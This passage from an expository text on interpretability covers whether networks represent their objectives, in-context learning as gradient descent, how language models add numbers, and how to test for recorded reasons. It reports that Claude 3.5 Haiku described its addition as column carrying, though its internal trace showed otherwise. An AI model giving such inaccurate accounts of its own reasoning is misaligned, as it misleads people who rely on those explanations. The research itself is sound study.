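$$E = -(w_{12}s_1s_2 + w_{13}s_1s_3 + w_{23}s_2s_3) = -(-1 + 1 - 1) = 1.$$

The first and third units each receive a total of 0, so they stay as they are. The second receives 1 from the first unit and 1 from the third, for a total of 2, and flips to 1. The network is now in the stored pattern, and its energy is −3. That number occurs nowhere in the network, since each unit's state is 1 or −1 and the total it receives can only be −2, 0 or 2.

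The second unit did receive enough input to determine how far its flip would lower the energy, since the fall of 4 is twice its total input of 2. The network can lower its energy without computing the energy's overall value, because each unit's input from its neighbours determines how much its own flip would change the energy.

Nothing in the network singles out $E$ as the quantity to lower, either. The cube of $E$ also falls at every flip, in this case from 1 to −27. Hopfield chose $E$ because it makes the proof simple.

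### Three claims about an objective

When people say that a system optimises something, they may mean any of three claims.

1. The system's behaviour fits the objective, so that someone who assumes it is lowering that quantity will usually predict it correctly.
2. The system's mechanism provably lowers the quantity, under conditions that one can state.
3. The system represents the quantity. Some internal state stands for its value, and later steps use that state accordingly.

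For energy, a Hopfield network with symmetric weights satisfies the first two claims but not the third.

A network can also settle into a stable state when its energy is not guaranteed to fall. Hopfield ran networks of 30 units with random weights that were not symmetric, so the proof no longer applied. Most still settled, though some went round in a cycle or wandered among a few similar states. He explained that the energy change at each flip now has one part that is always negative and another that is as likely to raise the energy as to lower it, so the energy tends to fall but does not always do so.

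The guarantee can fail completely with just two units. If the first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite state to the first, the states go from (1, 1) to (1, −1), then (−1, −1), then (−1, 1), and back to (1, 1). No quantity can fall at every step of a cycle. The units still follow the same update rule as before, but whether the network lowers some quantity at every step depends on how the weights in one direction compare with those in the other, and no unit has access to that comparison.

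The network's mechanism lowers its energy, though a user would probably describe its objective as recalling the right pattern, which fits its behaviour fairly well. When Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states, about 85% of runs ended in memories he had assigned, and about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. In a network of 100 units with 15 patterns, about half the patterns changed into something quite different even when the network started from them exactly. With symmetric weights, the energy falls in these runs just as it does in the successful ones. The three-unit network can fail in the same way, because the opposite of its stored pattern, (−1, −1, 1), also has an energy of −3. These failures can be predicted from the energy function, but they would surprise anyone who took accurate recall to be the network's objective.

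### One step of gradient descent as attention

A language model can learn a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. In 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed that models do this by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's weights a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Under this proposal, a forward pass would train a small model on the examples in the prompt and then use it to answer the question.

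The cleanest case is linear regression. The prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the small model predicts $y = w \cdot x$. Its loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

If the weights start at zero, the errors are just $-y_i$, and the weights after the step are $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a new input $x_q$, the query, the prediction is therefore

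$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention head can compute this sum. It takes the dot product of the query with each example, multiplies a value from that example by the result, and adds up the products. If the dot products use the inputs $x_i$ and the values are $y_i$, the total is the sum above, apart from the constant $\eta/N$, which the head's weights can supply. This form of attention is called linear attention. Most language models add a step called softmax, which turns the dot products into positive numbers that sum to one.

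Suppose the prompt contains two examples, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$ and $x = 2$ with $y = 4$. The query is 3 and the step size is 0.4. Gradient descent gives the small model a weight of $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so it predicts 6. The attention head multiplies the query by each input to get 3 and 6, multiplies these by the $y$ values to get 6 and 24, and scales the total of 30 by 0.2, which also gives 6.

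The loss fell from 5 to 0, but the head never computed the loss or the small model's weight of 2. The weight does appear if the software does the multiplications in the other order, adding up $y_i x_i$ before it brings in the query. So whether the "trained model" exists as a number inside the system can depend on how someone programmed the arithmetic.

One could just as well describe the head without mentioning learning, as adding up the known answers, weighted by how closely their inputs match the query. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this reading in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, but think it is too narrow because it is based on only one layer.

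With more layers, the description in terms of gradient descent does become more informative. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer changes the $y$ value stored with every example as well as the prediction for the query. It subtracts what the small model can already explain, so the next layer receives the remaining errors. With the same examples and a step size of 0.2, this happens:

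| Layers completed | Remaining error, first example | Remaining error, second example | Prediction for the query | Loss (not computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.08 |

The network explicitly represents each error, which measures how far the small model's prediction still is from one answer, and the next layer uses it to make the correction. But no activation stores the loss, which is half the average of the squared errors.

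The guarantee that the loss will fall is also more limited than Hopfield's. In the example with a single step, the loss falls only if the step size is between 0 and 0.8, and the upper limit depends on the data. Doubling the inputs and answers in both examples leaves the correct prediction for a query of 3 at 6, but the head with a step size of 0.4 now predicts 24. Its step raises the loss from 20 to 180, and the head has no mechanism for detecting the increase.

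### What small trained networks learn

The construction shows that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training produces such a layer. They trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems, each with ten examples and a newly drawn rule, so the layer could not succeed by remembering answers. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size and made nearly the same predictions. After a simple rescaling, its weights visibly matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer that worked equally well, which would be unlikely if the two layers did the task in different ways.

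On inputs outside the training range, the loss rose quickly for both the trained layer and gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that they had tuned the step size for the original range. The doubled example fails in the same way. This shared failure is some evidence that the layer had learned a fixed step, without any check on whether the step worked.

Networks with several layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step matched the networks closely. For a two-layer network that used the same weights twice, the researchers could again average the trained and constructed weights without loss of performance. This failed for five layers with separate weights, so the evidence in that case is mostly that the predictions agree.

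Later proofs help explain why training finds such solutions. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) showed that one step is the best that a single layer of linear attention can do. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed that the best layer in their setting takes a preconditioned step, which rescales the correction differently in different directions.

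The rescaling depends on the training problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that if inputs in training usually varied much more in one direction than another, a rule that compensates for this learns faster on typical prompts. In Cummins's terms, the network has this information by executing a rule. Its weights suit the usual spread of inputs, but no activation needs to represent that spread.

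For these small networks, the first two claims are well supported, though the second only for problems like those in training. The evidence all comes from networks that do regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and even a single layer with ordinary softmax attention needed a second head to correct its difference from gradient descent.

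### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that this work left open the question people cared about, which was whether training on ordinary text produces weights that make a transformer perform gradient descent. The work had shown only that such weights exist for a given task. Its small networks were trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models learn to predict text and acquire in-context learning along the way.

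They also compared von Oswald and colleagues' constructed weights with real ones. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection seems weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. A network could also do the same computation with hardly any zeros in its matrices if it stored its inputs along different directions.

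The order of the examples raises a better objection. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, as the formula for $\hat{y}$ shows. But reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. A model could instead process the examples one at a time, which would make their order matter, so Shen and colleagues also tested two common variants of gradient descent that do this. LLaMA's in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than either variant.

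In their main experiment, they gave LLaMA up to eight examples of a text classification task, either in the prompt or as training data for gradient descent. They then compared accuracy and the probabilities the model gave to its ten most likely next words. The two methods changed the probabilities in different ways, and their results agreed less than those of two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Gradient descent also needed far more data. On a set of news articles, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

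This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from training the whole model on the same examples. It is weaker evidence on whether a language model trains a small model within its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate that possibility by training only part of one layer, but they could not search all the parts that might act as the small model. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

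More recent work has proved an equivalence that covers real transformer blocks, but it is a different sort of equivalence. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that the context affects a block's feed-forward part only through the output of the attention layer. Let $a$ be that output without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix that it meets. Then

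$$W(a + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

So the context has the same effect as a change to the weights. If these were single numbers, with $W = 2$, $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the result would be 3, the same as with no context and $W = 3$. The network never makes this change. Dherin and colleagues describe it as part of a computation that is "never performed on the hardware".

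As the context grows word by word, it corresponds to a sequence of such changes, which the paper shows can be written as gradient descent. The paper also explains why this form alone proves little. Suppose a weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1, for whatever reason. The first change is a gradient descent step of size 1 on the loss $-3W$, and the second is a step of the same size on the loss $4W$. Any sequence of changes is gradient descent on losses chosen afterwards to fit it, and the result holds even for a network with random weights, so it supports only a very weak form of the first claim. The formula does give the ordinary squared error if the block uses linear attention and suitably chosen weights. The paper also reports experiments on small regression networks with softmax attention in which the implied changes tracked those of explicit training.

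The implied change in Dherin and colleagues' formula also differs from training in that it depends on the query, whereas training produces one set of weights that the model uses for every question. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in the text, with a separate change for each.

The question is still open. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent, which would bring the theory closer to real models. *Context Collapse* (2026) still calls the mechanism of in-context learning a central question for theory. Most of the proofs rely on a regression model that, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, "deliberately removes language semantics". For language models, even the first claim is uncertain, at least if the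 objective is squared error or the loss used in ordinary training.

### How to find out whether a network represents its loss

Training a probe to predict the objective would not show whether the third claim is true. A probe that can multiply pairs of states can compute the energy of any Hopfield network perfectly, but only because the energy is a sum of such products.

Showing convincingly that a network represents and uses its loss requires finding an internal variable that tracks the loss and changes the network's behaviour when a researcher alters it. In a regression network, this could be an activation that follows the loss across many prompts, including prompts where the loss is high but the inputs are small, since otherwise the activation might only measure input size. One could then copy its value from a run in which the small model fits the examples badly into a run in which it fits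 them well. If the network represents the loss and uses it to set the size of its corrections, it should now make unnecessary corrections. If it only carries out fixed steps, there should be no such variable to copy. One could start with the doubled example, because a network that used its loss could detect that a step had made the fit worse and take a smaller one.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of roughly this kind on Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward, and over 30 rounds it had to learn which choices paid best. A standard learning algorithm for such games, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q$ of the future reward from each choice. After each choice it computes an error,

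$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected, and the algorithm then raises its estimate.

Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a feature about halfway through the model whose activity correlated at 0.58 with this error. When they switched the feature off, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. In a second task, the model had to predict another learner's moves on a grid. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off unrelated features had little effect.

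The model therefore seems to represent something close to an error and to use it, which is more than anyone has shown for the energy of a Hopfield network. But this error measures how surprising one step was, not the total reward or a loss summed over the whole game. The layers in von Oswald and colleagues' construction also pass on individual errors without computing the total. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the feature's variation unexplained, so the feature may represent something broader, such as surprise in general. Raising its activity after an unsurprising reward would be one way to check. If the feature represents the error, the model should then choose the rewarded option more often.

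## Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some language models can add numbers correctly without writing out any steps. In the models they have examined most closely, researchers have found little sign of the procedure most people learned at school, which is to add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move on to the next column.

### Neurons with simple triggers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that do arithmetic, focusing on Meta's Llama3-8B. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, and Llama3-8B has a separate token for every number up to 1,000. It therefore has to choose the whole answer to a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" at once.

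They located the relevant parts by activation patching, replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. Only a few attention heads mattered, and these mostly copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the correct answer scored 0.96, on a scale where 1 is its score in the full model and 0 is its score with every component averaged.

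A neuron in a feed-forward part has an activation $h_n$ and a list of output weights $v_n$. The feed-forward part's output is the sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_n h_n v_n.$$

The model's last step turns its activations into a score for every token, so researchers can estimate which numbers each neuron makes more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

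Many of these neurons have triggers that a person can understand. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds when one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A third is active when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and it raises the score of 0. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that most activated the neuron and those the rule covers, so the labels are approximate.

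The following table uses invented numbers to show how such rules can together select 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, even though no rule does so alone.

| Possible answer | Between 140 and 160 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Even | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 156 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 168 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Without the rule for even numbers, 158 would still win. Without the rule for numbers ending in 8, it would tie with 156.

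Nikankin and colleagues ran two removal experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule and tested the model on problems it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that support the same answer. In the second experiment, they identified the rules that should apply to each problem and switched off neurons from several of them together. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

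### How one model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph shows two main routes, which together give 95. One route estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route determines the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

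The estimate of 92 doesn't have to be exact, because the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. The two routes can together give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Neither route needs a separate carrying step, since the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

A simple neuron cannot directly detect that a sum ends in 5. It adds a contribution from each digit and is active if the total is positive. Suppose it is active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so it must also be active for at least one of those, although neither sum ends in 5. But a neuron can respond to 6 + 9 alone, and a later step can collect all the pairs that give the same last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

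The model also uses this entry in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the attribution graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same features as before rather than the steps it described, though attribution graphs are incomplete and this one could have missed a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different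 process.

### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism that looks much more like a single algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they studied small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers return to zero on reaching a fixed value $p$, like hours on a clock. The networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum, 510°, is the same direction as 150°, or 5 o'clock.

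The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where each $k$ is a circle on which the numbers go round at a different speed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why one circle is not enough. With only $k = 1$ on the 12-hour clock, 5 scores 1, but 4 and 6 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding a circle with $k = 5$ raises the score of 5 to 2 and lowers the scores of 4 and 6 to 0, and no other number scores more than 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight such frequencies.

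Later work on small models supports this account. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), five frequencies were enough to preserve a model's ability to do modular addition, and the model needed them to perform well. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that the input to each neuron closely matches $\cos A + \cos B$, with one wave for each number being added. A nonlinear step can turn this into information about the sum of the two numbers. Squaring it, for example, produces the term $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$.

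Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this algorithm in three ordinary language models. They found that the activations for a number $a$ fit a shape they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

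Here $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model, and counting up by $T$ goes once round a circle. On the circle with $T = 10$, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

They used patching to check that the models use this shape. In GPT-J, an older open model, patching in the real activations for the first number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with a similar number of terms. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for $a + b$, and those of layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer.

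Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They acknowledge that the clock algorithm could be one of several methods working together.

### One mechanism described in two ways

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule about last digits, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, so it can equally well be part of a circle. The line and the circle with $T = 100$ can provide the estimate of size.

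Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the twelve-position circle on which it represents months. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They form groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

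The researchers tested this by patching activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so these errors often arose in converting the sum to a month. The researchers could also change the month the model gave by adjusting the circles for the sum, but the adjustment had to be ten times stronger than the original signal. They think this suggests that the circles may not fully control the later steps.

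This helps with a problem in the bag-of-heuristics account, which is that many of its rules depend on the result. A neuron that is active when the result is between 150 and 180 can help the model choose the right token only if the result is already available in some form. The neuron might add the sizes of the two numbers itself, since it computes a weighted sum of its inputs. But Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated that adding along GPT-J's straight line alone would give the exact answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in later layers may therefore read out a sum that earlier neurons computed.

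### Whether the addition is tacit

These models represent a good deal explicitly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "near 92" and "ends in 5" appear to be reason variables for the answer 95. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum 14 is an explicit intermediate result, because later steps turn it into a number or a month depending on the question.

The rule of addition is tacit in both the clock account and the bag-of-heuristics account, as it is in Dennett's calculator, because no activation represents it. The two accounts differ over how many mechanisms carry out the rule.

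Under Davies's condition of causal systematicity, a model tacitly knows the rule for addition if it has a common mechanism for it, such as rotating every pair of numbers in the same way. A model that only has separate rules for ranges and last digits may tacitly know each of those rules, but its behaviour as a whole merely conforms to addition.

Claude's table of one-digit sums is an intermediate case, like Evans's speaker who knows the words rather than each sentence separately. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so many sums share each entry. Damage to the entry for 6 and 9 should affect 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 36 + 58. The entries are close to explicit, because the model uses them much as Spitzer's other calculator uses its stored table. A feature represents the pair of digits, and its output weights supply the last digit of the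 answer.

### How each mechanism should fail

If the mechanisms differ, they should also make different mistakes.

| Mechanism | Typical mistake | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition with carrying | 10 too low, from a missed carry | Only where the last digits add up to 10 or more |
| Estimate of size plus last digit | 10 too low or too high | Where the estimate is poor |
| Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 10 too low or too high, or off by 100 | Where the model reads the largest circle or the line imprecisely |
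| Memorised list of whole sums | No regular pattern | Sums that were missing from training |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to sums were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A missed carry could explain only the low answers, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-J's usual mistakes do not come from carrying. It does not distinguish between the other two mechanisms that predict errors of 10, because numbers such as 85, 95 and 105 share both a last digit and a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

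Errors of 100 are more informative. When Feucht and colleagues patched the month question into an addition problem, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose. The two numbers have the same position on all four of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small.

Nikankin and colleagues checked 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that, on average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong. This is the opposite of what we might expect if the bag of heuristics failed when too few rules applied. However, the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems. The number of rules that apply to an unusual sum would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will get it right.

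Someone who can carry needs only one more column to add three-digit numbers, so larger numbers provide another test. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers up to 99 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, but only 23% with numbers up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the first study added an instruction to the prompt. GPT-J's activations for three-digit numbers also lie in a different region from those for smaller numbers, which suggests that it learned the two partly separately. Llama3-8B got 97% of sums right on the larger range, so partial rules can cover a wide range if training provides enough of them.

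These results come from models released by 2024 that read each number as a single token. Models that read one digit at a time may well add differently, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier studies that reported components for carrying in some language models. In models trained on addition from scratch, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that how numbers are split into tokens determines whether circles appear. With single-token numbers, several strategies worked, and the representations depended randomly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. One model may therefore have a common mechanism for addition while another that gives the same answers does not.

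## Decisions with and without recorded reasons in language models

Certain features were easy to accept as Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasons for answering 95 to an addition problem, because everyone agrees on what would be a good reason for that answer. With a factual answer, a medical suggestion or a refusal, a plausible explanation is easier to mistake for the cause, so a definite test helps.

### A test for a recorded reason

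A network has recorded a reason for a decision if three things are true:

1. Some internal variable stands for the reason.
2. Changing the variable changes the decision as the reason would.
3. The effect of the input on the decision passes through the variable.

A probe can give evidence that the variable exists, and swapping its value can show that it affects the decision. To find out whether the input affects the decision through the variable, a researcher also has to change the input while holding the variable at its old value.

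Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a certain city, and suppose it has a variable for the state. Let $D$ be the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin". With invented numbers, the four possible combinations might look like this:

| City in the question | State variable | $D$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | −6 | Austin |
| Dallas | California | 3 | Sacramento |
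| Oakland | Texas | −3 | Austin |
| Oakland | California | 6 | Sacramento |

Changing the variable alone raises $D$ by 9. Changing the city alone, with the variable held at Texas, raises it by 3. So three quarters of the total change of 12 passes through the variable and the rest goes round it. Someone who had only tried the swap in the second row would have seen the answer change and might have thought that the variable was the only route. (The two parts add up neatly here, but they need not if the routes interact.)

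The test's result is therefore a matter of degree, and it is only as reliable as the researcher's control of the variable. If the network has a second copy of "Texas" that nobody has found, the copy's effect will look like a computation that doesn't use "Texas" at all.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin".

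The researchers checked the graph by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something else. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

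The model has a variable for the state, and changing it from Texas to California changes the answer as it should if Dallas were in California. But the trace also contains a shortcut that leads from Dallas to Austin without the intermediate step. Texas is therefore a recorded reason for the answer but not its only cause, and changing the variable does not show how much each route normally contributes.

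The example is also hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from the successes.

### How often models take the intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate answers across a range of tasks. For example, the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, or give the birth year of a film's director. The prompts gave ten examples of inputs and final answers but did not mention the steps.

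They examined the model's activations with the logit lens, which treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and ranks words by how likely the model would then be to output them. An intermediate answer's score was 1 divided by its rank, so an answer ranked tenth scored 1/10. They took the highest score across all layers and counted only examples in which the model got both steps and the whole task right.

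In Llama 3 3B, a small model, the antonym appeared in nearly every example of the Spanish task, but the director appeared in almost none of the film examples. Overall, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate step was usually either clearly visible or barely visible. Even tasks as similar as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" gave different results. Visibility was only weakly related to accuracy.

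The model tended to skip the visible step when roughly the same shift turned its representation of each input into its representation of the answer. Across twelve tasks, this accounted for about 65% of the variation in how strongly the step appeared. The result suggests that training can lead the model to compute in one step a relation that people would break into two.

Cases where the logit lens clearly shows an intermediate step are better evidence than cases where it shows none, because a model might store the step, such as the director, in a form that the lens can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods decode only some of what a model represents, but they report that interventions supported their readings.

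A model can also compute the intermediate answer but not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this often happened in the higher layers. An unused "Texas" would explicitly represent a good reason, but it wouldn't be a reason for the model's answer. Such failures may help explain why models often know both facts but fail to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that this happened in 72% of cases with the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% with the largest, which has 405 billion weights.

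Shortcuts matter most when a fact changes. A study of edits to models' knowledge, described in the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), found that failures often came from neurons linking the first item directly to the last. If someone edited a model to put Dallas in California, these neurons would still favour Austin as the capital of the city's state. The interventions in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggest that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions.

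One way to rule out shortcuts is to use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Memorised answers can't account for those successes, since no text outside the experiment contained the invented fact.

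More recent models do better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without any written working, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These figures measure accuracy and don't directly show how the models reached their answers. But very few texts can have linked Tesla's death to radon, so a model that answers correctly probably has some internal state for the number 86.

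### A diagnosis the prompt does not name

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

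The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off, and the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

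Here the diagnosis is a recorded reason in much the same sense as Texas. The model represents it, and without that representation the model suggests the question that a doctor might ask if preeclampsia had been ruled out. Nobody changed the patient's symptoms while holding the diagnosis fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the symptoms also affect the suggestion directly.

The analysis was less successful in a harder case. Given a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain would help to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness led to features for heart failure, but the features for acute coronary syndrome had only weak links to anything in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues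 could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis or had been influenced by the danger of one of them.

The model's written rationale was that chest pain would change the diagnosis and the urgency. That is a good reason for the question and may be the model's reason, but the trace is not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

### Refusing a request

The obvious reason for a language model to refuse a request is that the request is harmful. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a language model's activations tracks whether the model will refuse, and that changing the activations along this direction changes whether it does. Researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness, which would make the decision and its reason the same variable.

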